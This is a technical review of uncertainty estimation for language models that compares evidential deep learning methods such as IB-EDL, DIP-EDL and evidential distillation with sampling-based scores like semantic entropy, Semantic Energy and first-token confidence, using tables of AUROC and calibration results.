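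Li and colleagues report a similar gap for VID, another evidential method. On MMLU mathematics, its top probability reached an AUROC of 0.916, while its uncertainty mass reached 0.666. Top probability also worked better for detecting MMLU questions in Chun and colleagues' results with ETN. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no evidence score, reached 0.914 on the mathematics questions, only about two percentage points below IB-EDL.

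### Does the error affect every method equally?

The five-option setting predates IB-EDL. According to McNamara, it appears to come from the Laplace-LoRA code and was still present in the code for C-LoRA, a more recent method. She argues that it doesn't bias the comparisons within each paper, because each paper applied it to all the methods tested. On this view, the only errors are in the absolute values and in comparisons across datasets or with figures from other papers.

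The same setting can still affect methods differently. An evidential model gives an option with no evidence a concentration of 1, which always takes some probability from the other options, whereas softmax gives an option with a very low logit almost no probability. In the electricity example, a fifth option with an output of −6 would lower the evidential model's top probability from 0.58 to 0.54 but leave the softmax probability at 0.98. The published gap between IB-EDL and ordinary fine-tuning fits this explanation, since it is very large on ARC, where the option counts differed, and small on MMLU, where they matched.

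The ranking of the evidential methods changes too. With the five options in the original code, IB-EDL beat plain EDL on all four datasets. With four options, it still did better on both ARC datasets but did worse on CommonsenseQA and mathematics. Its corrected AUROCs on the ARC datasets, 0.670 and 0.596, are close to the 0.631 and 0.581 that Li and colleagues published for ordinary fine-tuning. McNamara did not rerun ordinary fine-tuning, so nobody has yet compared it with IB-EDL using matched options.

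Li and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to McNamara's paper. An article about IB-EDL from their institute, MCML (2025), came out before that paper, in December 2025, and discusses open-ended text as a remaining challenge.

The correction does not undermine IB-EDL's calibration result on OpenBookQA, where the option count was right, and McNamara found a similarly low ECE in her own runs. The calibration results on unfamiliar ARC questions are less certain. She did not recheck them, and if those tests used the same setting, the extra option would have lowered the model's confidence there too.

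The corrected AUROCs are rough because each comes from a single training run, whereas Li and colleagues averaged three. For IB-EDL on mathematics, the two implementations differ by 0.142, and an earlier version of McNamara's paper gave 0.804 for the separate implementation instead of 0.723. Even with the same code and the same five-option error, her plain EDL model scored 0.855 on ARC-Easy, compared with the published 0.748. Variation of this size is too small to explain IB-EDL's drop of 0.365 on ARC-Easy, which came from scoring the same questions with one option fewer. But it is large enough that IB-EDL could be either a good detector of mathematics questions or only a fair one.

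## Does trained evidence measure what the model does not know?

With the option counts matched, IB-EDL's uncertainty mass barely separated ARC-Easy questions from those the model was fine-tuned on. One possible reason is that the training data show which answer is correct, but not how much evidence the model should have or how uncertain it should be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raised this objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, and it applies to any method that tries to learn a distribution over probabilities by minimizing a loss on ordinary labels.

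### Labels give no target for the total strength

Suppose a question has two options, and annotators choose the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. An evidential model should learn expected probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but it also has to settle on a total strength S. A common evidential loss averages cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) when y is the correct option. Averaged over the annotators' labels, the loss is

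L(S) = 0.7 [ψ(S) − ψ(0.7S)] + 0.3 [ψ(S) − ψ(0.3S)]

The table gives this loss for several values of S. The last column gives the squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues and IB-EDL use, without any penalty.

| Total strength S | Evidential cross-entropy | Squared error plus variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6640 | 0.4582 |
| 100 | 0.6159 | 0.4242 |
| 1,000 | 0.6114 | 0.4204 |
| without limit | 0.6109 | 0.4200 |

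Both losses fall as S rises, because any spread around the right average adds to the loss. The best value of S is therefore infinite, which would make the model completely certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If a trained model has a finite S, either a penalty limited it or training stopped while S was still growing.

The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula. The average loss is the same whether 7 of 10 annotators chose the first option or 700 of 1,000 did, so the best S is the same too. But someone who started from concentrations of (1, 1) and counted the labels would reach (8, 4) after ten labels and (701, 301) after a thousand.

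### How the penalty sets the evidence

Shen, Ryu and colleagues worked out what evidential training does learn, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They showed that several evidential losses with different motivations all train the network to match a fixed target distribution. For evidential cross-entropy with a KL penalty of weight λ on the whole Dirichlet distribution, the target is

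αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ, so that S = K + 1/λ

where pₖ is the true probability of option k. The table applies this to the two-option question and splits the resulting entropy into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

| λ | Concentrations | S | Uncertainty mass | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 3 | 0.667 | 0.54 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | 12 | 0.167 | 0.60 | 0.040 |
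| 0.01 | (71, 31) | 102 | 0.020 | 0.61 | 0.005 |

With λ = 0.1, the model behaves as if it had been trained on ten labels for the question, regardless of the actual number. The epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on a setting the developer chose. The aleatoric uncertainty also changes with λ, although the annotators' disagreement is the same in all three rows.

The target also gives every familiar question the same S. For a model trained on four-option questions with λ = 0.01, the target uncertainty mass would be 4/104, or 0.038, whether the subject is common or obscure. Uncertainty would vary among familiar questions only if the model missed this target.

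Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) derive the same formula in a different way in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They prove that this kind of training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, but in an unusual statistical model that gives each training example its own independent set of probabilities. Evidence therefore can't accumulate across examples. It is like tossing a separate coin once for each example and counting the result 1/λ times.

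The exact formula doesn't cover every method. The squared-error loss has a fixed target but no simple expression for it, and the unified account doesn't include I-EDL's loss. But the underlying problem is more general than the formula. If a loss is averaged over individual examples and the network can fit each question separately, the best output for a question depends only on its label proportions and the penalty. The level of evidence is set by the penalty weight β in IB-EDL and by an explicit target in ETN.

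Shen and colleagues also say that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues contain an error. Those proofs treat the entropy of an infinitely narrow continuous distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity. Their own derivation doesn't rely on that step and still shows that epistemic uncertainty does not vanish as the amount of data grows.

Both derivations assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training rarely does. Evidence might still reflect how much relevant training data there was by accident, for instance if a network raised its evidence for common patterns before rare ones, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

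### More data, the same uncertainty

Shen and colleagues trained four evidential methods on different-sized samples of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy and epistemic uncertainty on held-out photographs. Accuracy rose with the amount of training data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. When they varied λ, the measured aleatoric uncertainty changed, as the theory predicts.

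They argue that such methods still often detect out-of-distribution images well because evidential training resembles an existing technique based on energy, defined as −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). That technique trains an ordinary classifier to have low energy on familiar inputs and high energy on unfamiliar ones. If a network's concentrations are its exponentiated logits, its energy is −log S. Training it to have a high S on familiar inputs and a low S on unfamiliar ones is then equivalent to training on energy, and requires no estimate of how much the network knows.

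The effect of λ fits this account. With ten classes, λ = 0.1 gives familiar images a target S of 20, while an image with no evidence has an S of 10. Reducing λ to 0.0001 raises the target to 10,010, so the two values are much further apart. Shen and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on four sets of unfamiliar images, and smaller values generally improved detection.

The comparison with energy is closest for methods that include unfamiliar examples in training. Most evidential methods for language models don't, so nothing in their loss explicitly lowers S on unfamiliar questions. The formula for the target doesn't determine S on those questions either, because it only applies to inputs from the training distribution.

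Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single trained model. They propose accounting for model uncertainty by measuring how much predictions differ across the many models that the same data could have produced. With more data, these predictions should become more similar for familiar inputs but still differ for unfamiliar ones. Their method, Bootstrap-Distill, trains several classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. It was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and errors on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. The drawback is that it requires extra training.

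### Reading a review's sentiment from S

The main "Mirage" experiments used images, but *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an odd result in a language model. Davies and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an encoder model that reads a whole text and classifies it, with an evidential loss. They then trained simple classifiers to guess each text's class from the total strength S alone.

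If S measured how much the model knew about a text, it should be a poor predictor of whether a film review was positive or negative. The table compares the best of the three simple classifiers with BERT itself. The last row gives results for an image network trained on handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy from S alone | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, sentiment | 2 | 94.3% | 94.0% |
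| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 2 | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Blogs, author's gender | 2 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Newsgroups, topic | 20 | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10 | 37.9% | 98.1% |

On the film reviews, S was nearly constant within each predicted class, so it hardly distinguished typical reviews from strange ones in the same class. A fixed target would produce roughly this pattern, although the simple theory predicts one value for both classes.

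Davies and colleagues attribute the difference between classes to misclassification. The KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes should make training suppress evidence more for classes that the model often confuses. In their test on 90 classifiers of digit images, the correlation between uncertainty and recall (the share of a digit's images classified correctly) was −0.9975. If this explanation is right, S mixes the difficulty of a class with the model's lack of knowledge, two things that evidential methods are meant to separate.

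That correlation comes from images, and Davies and colleagues leave open why the effect is so much stronger in text. S can also give high accuracy when the classes have similar amounts of evidence. If every positive review had an S of 50.0 and every negative one had 50.1, a simple classifier could separate them perfectly.

The effect nearly disappeared with Prior Networks, a related method that trains on unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. With this method, S predicted the sentiment of film reviews with only 55% accuracy, close to chance.

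### Counting strings in *Moby-Dick*

Unlike BERT, which classifies whole texts, generative models predict one token at a time. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether evidence tracks training experience in next-token prediction. Wang trained a tiny two-layer model on about a million characters of *Moby-Dick* to predict each character from the previous eight. The corpus was small enough to count exactly how often each eight-character string occurred in training, and this count served as the true amount of support.

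The usual output adds 1 for each option, which is a disadvantage here, as it was with a whole vocabulary of tokens. The simplified text of *Moby-Dick* has 48 distinct characters, so a top probability of 0.99 requires an S of at least 4,700. So a model with this output can't represent a confident prediction based on three observations. Wang therefore also tested a "decoupled" output, αₖ = S × mₖ, in which one part of the network produces the probabilities m and another produces S.

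Some models also learned to match S to the true counts. Wang withheld the count labels for 20% of the strings, although these strings still took part in ordinary training. The main tests used withheld strings that occurred at least twice and almost always had the same next character:

- a rank correlation between S and the true count, after removing what the model's confidence already explained
- pairs of strings with the same predicted character and nearly equal confidence, one seen at most twice and the other at least 20 times, to see how often S was higher for the common one

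A separate test used the AUROC of uncertainty mass for detecting strings in later chapters that had never occurred in training.

| Output and training | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC for unseen strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual output, evidential loss | −0.036 | 55% | 0.522 | 48.9% |
| Decoupled output, evidential loss | 0.001 | 53% | 0.508 | 44.5% |
| Decoupled output, evidential loss and counts | 0.022 | 58% | 0.562 | 44.1% |
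| Decoupled output, cross-entropy and counts | 0.201 | 82% | 0.772 | 48.3% |

Without count labels, S carried almost no information about the model's experience beyond what its confidence already provided. Separating S from the probabilities made it possible for the model to express thin support, but didn't train it when to do so. With ordinary cross-entropy, adding count labels made S clearly more informative about experience, even for strings that had no count labels in training.

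The evidential loss interfered with learning from the count labels. With the same weight on those labels, the correlation was close to zero. Raising that weight more than thirtyfold brought the correlation to 0.133 in a single run, but accuracy fell to 33.6%.

The model learned the counts, but its uncertainty mass did not help identify its errors. Wang ranked the test predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate over every possible cutoff. The average was 28.3% with predictions ranked by ordinary entropy and 51.5% with uncertainty mass. The model was wrong on 51.7% of characters overall, so uncertainty mass did no better than a random order. More than half of the errors occurred on strings that appeared in training, where the next character was often ambiguous.

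The experiment covers one novel and one very small model. It also uses a narrow notion of support, since a model can know a subject well without having seen a particular string about it. The learned S was also an inaccurate count. It was typically off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 1.4 for guessing the same value for every string, though a constant guess benefits from most strings being rare. The experiment is still the most direct test so far of whether a language model's evidence behaves like a count, and standard evidential training failed it.

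### Giving the model a spread to imitate

*Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applies a version of Shen and colleagues' remedy to language models, replacing single labels with the varied predictions of a "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher gives three probabilities for the first of two options. Values of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 indicate fairly low uncertainty around an average of 0.7. Values of 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 have the same average but indicate much more uncertainty. A Dirichlet distribution with the same average and variance as the predictions would need a total strength, S, of about 790 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the training data now contain a target for S.

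The method works as follows:

1. The teacher answers each training question several times, under different conditions, and gives a full set of probabilities each time.
2. The student, which starts as a copy of the same language model, reads the question once and outputs concentrations αₖ = 1 + softplus(zₖ).
3. Training raises the density that the student's Dirichlet distribution assigns to the teacher's sets of probabilities, by updating LoRA weights and the output layer.
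4. Training stops when the student's predictions of the correct labels stop improving. The labels play no other part.

The paper tests two teachers, both based on Mistral-7B-Instruct. BayesPE runs the same question through 10 to 20 differently worded prompts and weights the prompts by how well they do on a small labelled set. Laplace-LoRA uses 10,000 sampled sets of weights. For comparison, the paper also trains a softmax student on only the teacher's average probabilities. Both students need only a single pass, so they are much faster than their teachers. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher could be a commercial model that provides probabilities but not weights.

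Two of the four datasets are Amazon product reviews and film reviews (SST2), both labeled by sentiment. The other two are YouTube comments, with two classes, and Yahoo questions, with ten topics. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Teacher | Model | Amazon | SST2 | YouTube | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPE | teacher | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 19.4 |
| BayesPE | Dirichlet student | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
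| BayesPE | softmax student | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | teacher | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Dirichlet student | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | softmax student | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With BayesPE as the teacher, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the teacher on three datasets and much worse on YouTube. With the stronger Laplace-LoRA teacher, the softmax student had lower ECE than the Dirichlet student on three of the four datasets, so the Dirichlet output gave no general advantage. Student accuracy was at most a percentage point below the teacher's and sometimes higher. On Yahoo, for example, the Dirichlet student reached 61.0% compared with 59.3% for BayesPE, and 73.2% compared with 71.7% for Laplace-LoRA.

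A model that copied its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvements to side effects, such as early stopping and regularization by the Dirichlet distribution.

### Does the student keep the teacher's epistemic uncertainty?

Nemani and colleagues trained students on Amazon reviews and tested them on the other three datasets to find out how the models handle unfamiliar data. They split each model's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The table gives the averages with BayesPE as the teacher.

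| Unfamiliar data | Teacher, epistemic | Student, epistemic | Teacher, aleatoric | Student, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| YouTube | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Yahoo | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 2.07 |

On the YouTube comments, epistemic uncertainty made up about a third of the teacher's total uncertainty but only 5% of the student's. The student's total uncertainty was higher, and nearly all of the increase was in aleatoric uncertainty, the part attributed to the data. According to the paper, the Dirichlet output can underestimate epistemic uncertainty on some datasets.

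The output formula may be partly responsible. Suppose half of the teacher's prompts give "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The total entropy is 0.69, of which 0.64 is epistemic, because each prediction is nearly certain but the two halves disagree. The student can't reproduce this pattern because all of its concentrations are above 1, so its distribution can't have a peak at each end. With two options, its epistemic uncertainty is at most about 0.19, when both concentrations are close to 1, and the other 0.50 is counted as aleatoric.

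The student was nevertheless better than its teacher at detecting unfamiliar data. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Unfamiliar data | Teacher, epistemic | Student, epistemic | Student, aleatoric | Student, total | Softmax student, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

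The SST2 result is the most revealing because the teacher's prompts disagreed no more about film reviews than about product reviews, so the student can't have learned to tell them apart from the teacher's disagreement. On YouTube and Yahoo, the student's aleatoric score separated the datasets better than its epistemic score, which is meant for that purpose. The Yahoo figures also compare ten classes with two, so the entropies are on different scales, as they were in the IB-EDL tests with mismatched option counts.

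A further experiment suggests that the student can predict well without varying S from one text to the next. With the Laplace-LoRA teacher, fixing S at five times the number of classes for every input reduced the ECE from 1.9 to 0.3 points on SST2 and from 2.1 to 1.8 on YouTube. Letting the student predict S for each input worked better on Amazon and Yahoo. A constant S cannot indicate which texts are unfamiliar, but ECE doesn't measure this failure because calibration depends only on the expected probabilities. The fixed-S figures come from single runs.

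Distillation therefore answers the theoretical objection, since it gives the student a real target for its uncertainty, but these students reproduced the target only loosely. Nemani and colleagues compare only averages and distributions, so their results don't show whether teacher and student are uncertain about the same texts. Even a student that matched its teacher exactly would estimate uncertainty only as well as the teacher does. Disagreement between prompts measures how much a model's answers depend on wording, and a model that has confidently learned a falsehood may repeat it however the question is worded.

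### Evidence from nearby training examples

Carlotti and colleagues instead propose estimating the missing count directly. Their method, DIP-EDL, trains an ordinary classifier and, separately, a model of how densely the training data cover each region of the input space. The evidence for option k is the number of training examples, times the density around the input, times the classifier's probability for k. Evidence therefore grows with the size of the training set and falls towards zero far from the data.

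This worked well on images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DIP-EDL detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for plain EDL and 0.96 for an ensemble of several networks. Plain EDL was a weak baseline, with an average accuracy of only 75%. Removing the density model reduced the AUROC to 0.50, while removing the classifier left it unchanged, so all of the detection came from the density model. Spectra of stars and galaxies were harder, and DIP-EDL reached 0.68 on them, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble.

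Carlotti and colleagues did not test language models, where the method would face two difficulties. Density is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and a language model represents each text with thousands of features. It is also unclear which training data the density estimate should include. A model fine-tuned on science questions may have learned a great deal about contract law in pretraining, so an estimate based only on the fine-tuning data would understate its knowledge.

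### A useful score need not be a faithful one

Evidential methods can also be defended without claiming that they measure knowledge. An operator who wants to catch unfamiliar questions needs only a score that is higher for them. Shen and colleagues accept this defence for out-of-distribution detection, for which they consider evidential methods efficient.

The defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up most of what made evidence attractive. A count of observations would mean the same thing in every task, whereas a score that is merely useful has to be tested in each one. The *Moby-Dick* model's uncertainty mass, for example, was useful for recognising unseen strings but useless for finding errors. The scale of the score also depends on λ or a similar setting, so a threshold that works for one model may fail after retraining.

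Among these language models, the strongest result in favour of trained evidence is the Dirichlet student's AUROC of 0.82 on SST2, against 0.45 for the softmax student. But the Dirichlet student's total entropy, which depends only on its expected probabilities, also scored 0.82. Evidential training seems to have improved the probabilities, as it did with ETN, and the amount of evidence added nothing to them.

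## How do evidential scores compare with sampling several answers?

Evidential scores need only one pass through the model, whatever their evidence measures. The main alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Sampling takes more compute, but it works on free text, where evidential fine-tuning has produced few good results so far.

### How semantic entropy works

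The best-known sampling method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues took further in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, often ten, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
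2. A second model, trained to judge entailment, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong together, but "Canberra" and "a city in Australia" don't, because only the first entails the second.
3. Each group C gets a probability p(C). The original version rescales the model's probabilities for the sampled answers so that they sum to one, then adds up those in the group. Discrete semantic entropy, the variant that *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes, uses the group's share of the samples instead.
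4. The score is the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

The table works through ten invented answers with the discrete version.

| Meaning | Answers | p(C) | −p(C) ln p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to put the score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.39 here. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would also have scored 2.30.

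The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who received "Canberra" and a user who received "Sydney" would both see 0.90.

Sampling ten answers in addition to the one shown to the user takes eleven generations, plus the entailment checks. Comparing all 45 pairs of the ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks, but comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group is enough and takes at most 48 in the example. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian estimator that matches the performance of earlier ones with 41% fewer generations on average. Training a probe, a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, reduces computation further but lowers precision by about 10%, according to *SEReDeEP*.

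### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If all ten answers are "Sydney", they form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers.

Sampled answers are often wrong even when they all agree. Ma and colleagues' precision–recall figures in *Semantic Energy* imply that, among questions where all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers agreed, the answers were wrong on 44% in CSQA and 25% in TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23% and 14%.

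According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy treats confident mistakes as separate from the errors the method targets, which are invented answers that change from sample to sample. Yeom and colleagues also examined cases in which a model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began its reply with a different one. From the smallest model to the largest, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama models. It stayed near 0.30 in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. More probable errors recur in more samples, so semantic entropy may work less well on larger models.

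Evidential scores are supposed to help when all the sampled answers agree, since a model could repeat a mistake for which it has little support. The results so far are modest. Raw logits did only somewhat better than chance on the questions with unanimous answers.

### LogTokU against semantic entropy on TruthfulQA

Ma and colleagues compared LogTokU with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, using six Llama models. In the main experiment, they counted an answer as correct if its BLEURT score, a learned measure of similarity to a reference answer, was above 0.5. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct judging whether each answer meant the same as one of the reference answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

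| Model | LogTokU, BLEURT | Token entropy, BLEURT | Semantic entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, judge | Token entropy, judge | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
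| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

LogTokU's average lead over semantic entropy falls from 0.185 with BLEURT to 0.041 with the language-model judge. Most of the change comes from LogTokU, whose average drops from 0.73 to 0.61, while semantic entropy's rises from 0.54 to 0.57. LogTokU no longer leads on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where it scored 0.5670 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.5672. LogTokU's lead over token entropy, which also needs only one pass, falls from 0.055 to 0.028.

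The judge is a small model from the same family as some of the models it graded, so its verdicts aren't fully reliable either. But the large gap in the main experiment clearly depends on BLEURT.

Answer length may be one reason for LogTokU's AUROC. A long, true answer can differ from a short reference and so get a low BLEURT score. LogTokU's response score averages the 25 least reliable tokens, and a long answer has more unreliable tokens to draw from. Both scores might therefore be lower for long answers, which would raise the AUROC even if LogTokU didn't detect falsehoods. This is a guess, because Ma and colleagues don't report how either score varies with length, but it would fit the drop in LogTokU's AUROC when the score includes every token.

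LogTokU's score of 0.80 on the 13-billion-parameter model also comes from the best of seven settings tried on the same benchmark. Token entropy used that same setting, while the sampling methods used their defaults.

### Why did semantic entropy do so badly?

Changing the correctness measure explains most of LogTokU's advantage, but semantic entropy still scores 0.54 to 0.60 after the change. The sampling temperature may have lowered its score. Ma and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every gap between logits before softmax. If a model would normally give one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at that temperature. The chance that all ten samples give the first answer rises from 11% to 55%, so semantic entropy would be zero on more than half of such questions.

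TruthfulQA is an awkward benchmark for the method because a model that has absorbed a common misconception will tend to repeat it. Ma and colleagues give a different explanation, that sampling cannot detect when a question has several good answers. Ten samples that name ten different presidents have the maximum semantic entropy, though all ten may be right. Either problem could push the AUROC towards 0.5, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

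One of the other baselines looks wrong. Length-normalized entropy, which averages token probabilities over the sampled answers, scored between 0.41 and 0.48 on all six models with BLEURT and between 0.43 and 0.46 with the judge. It should not be consistently worse than guessing, because ordinary token entropy uses the same models' probabilities and is better than guessing. The samples may differ systematically from the answers being graded, or the code may contain an error.

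On other benchmarks, semantic entropy is usually well above chance. Ma and colleagues used it as the baseline in *Semantic Energy*. Across all questions, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.72 on CSQA and 0.70 on TriviaQA, and for ERNIE it was 0.77 and 0.75. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) ran it with 16 samples from Gemma-2-9B in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. It scored 0.71 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. On TriviaQA it scored 0.81 with a supporting passage and 0.72 without one.

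Semantic entropy again came close to chance on two multiple-choice datasets, with 0.54 on OpenBookQA and 0.53 on ARC-Challenge. This is not very surprising, because when the answer is a single letter, one pass already gives the exact probability of every option, and sampling can only approximate it. A letter with a probability of 0.95 has a 44% chance of appearing in all 16 samples, which would give it a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a letter with a probability of 0.999 would get.

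The near-chance scores on TruthfulQA therefore don't reliably indicate how well semantic entropy performs on short factual questions. Still, Manchingal and colleagues' experiments give some support to Ma and colleagues' broader claim that sampling often isn't worth the extra computation. The entropy of the first answer token, computed from a single pass, beat semantic entropy on all five datasets, although the margin on TriviaQA without a passage was only 0.006.

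### Confidence in the first token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this kind of score more thoroughly. Their method skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with real content. It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and computes the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

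φ = 1 − H / ln 100

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, φ is 0.93. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 0.70.

Three models answered 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, without supporting documents. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged the answers. The main comparison was with semantic agreement, which groups sampled answers in the same way as semantic entropy but reports the share that agree with the answer given to the user. Unlike semantic entropy, it therefore scores the answer itself. In the Australian example, "Canberra" would get 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. Gabriel and Wang used ten samples at a temperature of 0.7 and also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROCs.

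| Dataset | Model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

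First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang say that their score matches semantic agreement, not that it is generally better. Their score needs one generation instead of eleven. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

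This result is a problem for evidential methods as well as for sampling. First-token confidence uses only probabilities, which LogTokU considers inadequate. That objection is based on questions with many good answers, but a typical trivia question has one. The result also fits Snel and Oh's finding that entropy works best on the first token of a hallucinated stretch. Any evidential score for short factual answers should have to beat first-token confidence, preferably in a comparison that uses the logits and probabilities of the same token.

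The method has a weakness, because a wrong answer can begin correctly. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. In their tests on two sets of short questions, 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 37% of the 70-billion-parameter version's were of this kind. In these errors, the model gave the right answer's opening tokens at least 0.2 of the probability and started with one of them, but then completed the answer incorrectly. First-token confidence can be high on such errors, whereas sampling several full answers might reveal that they disagree.

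Alternative spellings cause the opposite problem. In another example from the same paper, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral, and the model divides about half its probability among tokens such as "Saint", "St" and "C". First-token entropy counts this as uncertainty, though the meaning is the same. Semantic entropy was designed to avoid that mistake. Yeom and colleagues found that the splitting largely disappears in large instruction-tuned models, but Gabriel and Wang tested only short English answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

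### Semantic Energy: logits over grouped answers

Some researchers combine sampling with ideas from evidential methods. *Semantic Energy*, from Ma and colleagues, keeps the sampling and grouping steps of semantic entropy but replaces the probabilities with logits. It treats a token's negative logit as its energy, by analogy with physics, where lower-energy states are more stable. The method averages the energy over the tokens of each answer, adds up these averages within a group and divides by the total number of samples. Every answer receives the score of its group, and a lower score means a more reliable answer.

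Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and all ten answers to each question agree. Semantic entropy is then zero for both questions. But if the average logit is 20 for the first question and 15 for the second, the evidential scores are −20 and −15, so the first answer looks more reliable.

The table gives the AUROC on all questions, including those on which the samples disagreed.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy |
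|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 |

The gains range from 0.028 to 0.059, but the score is still not a strong filter. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers, it also accepted 64% to 75% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% to 79% for semantic entropy.

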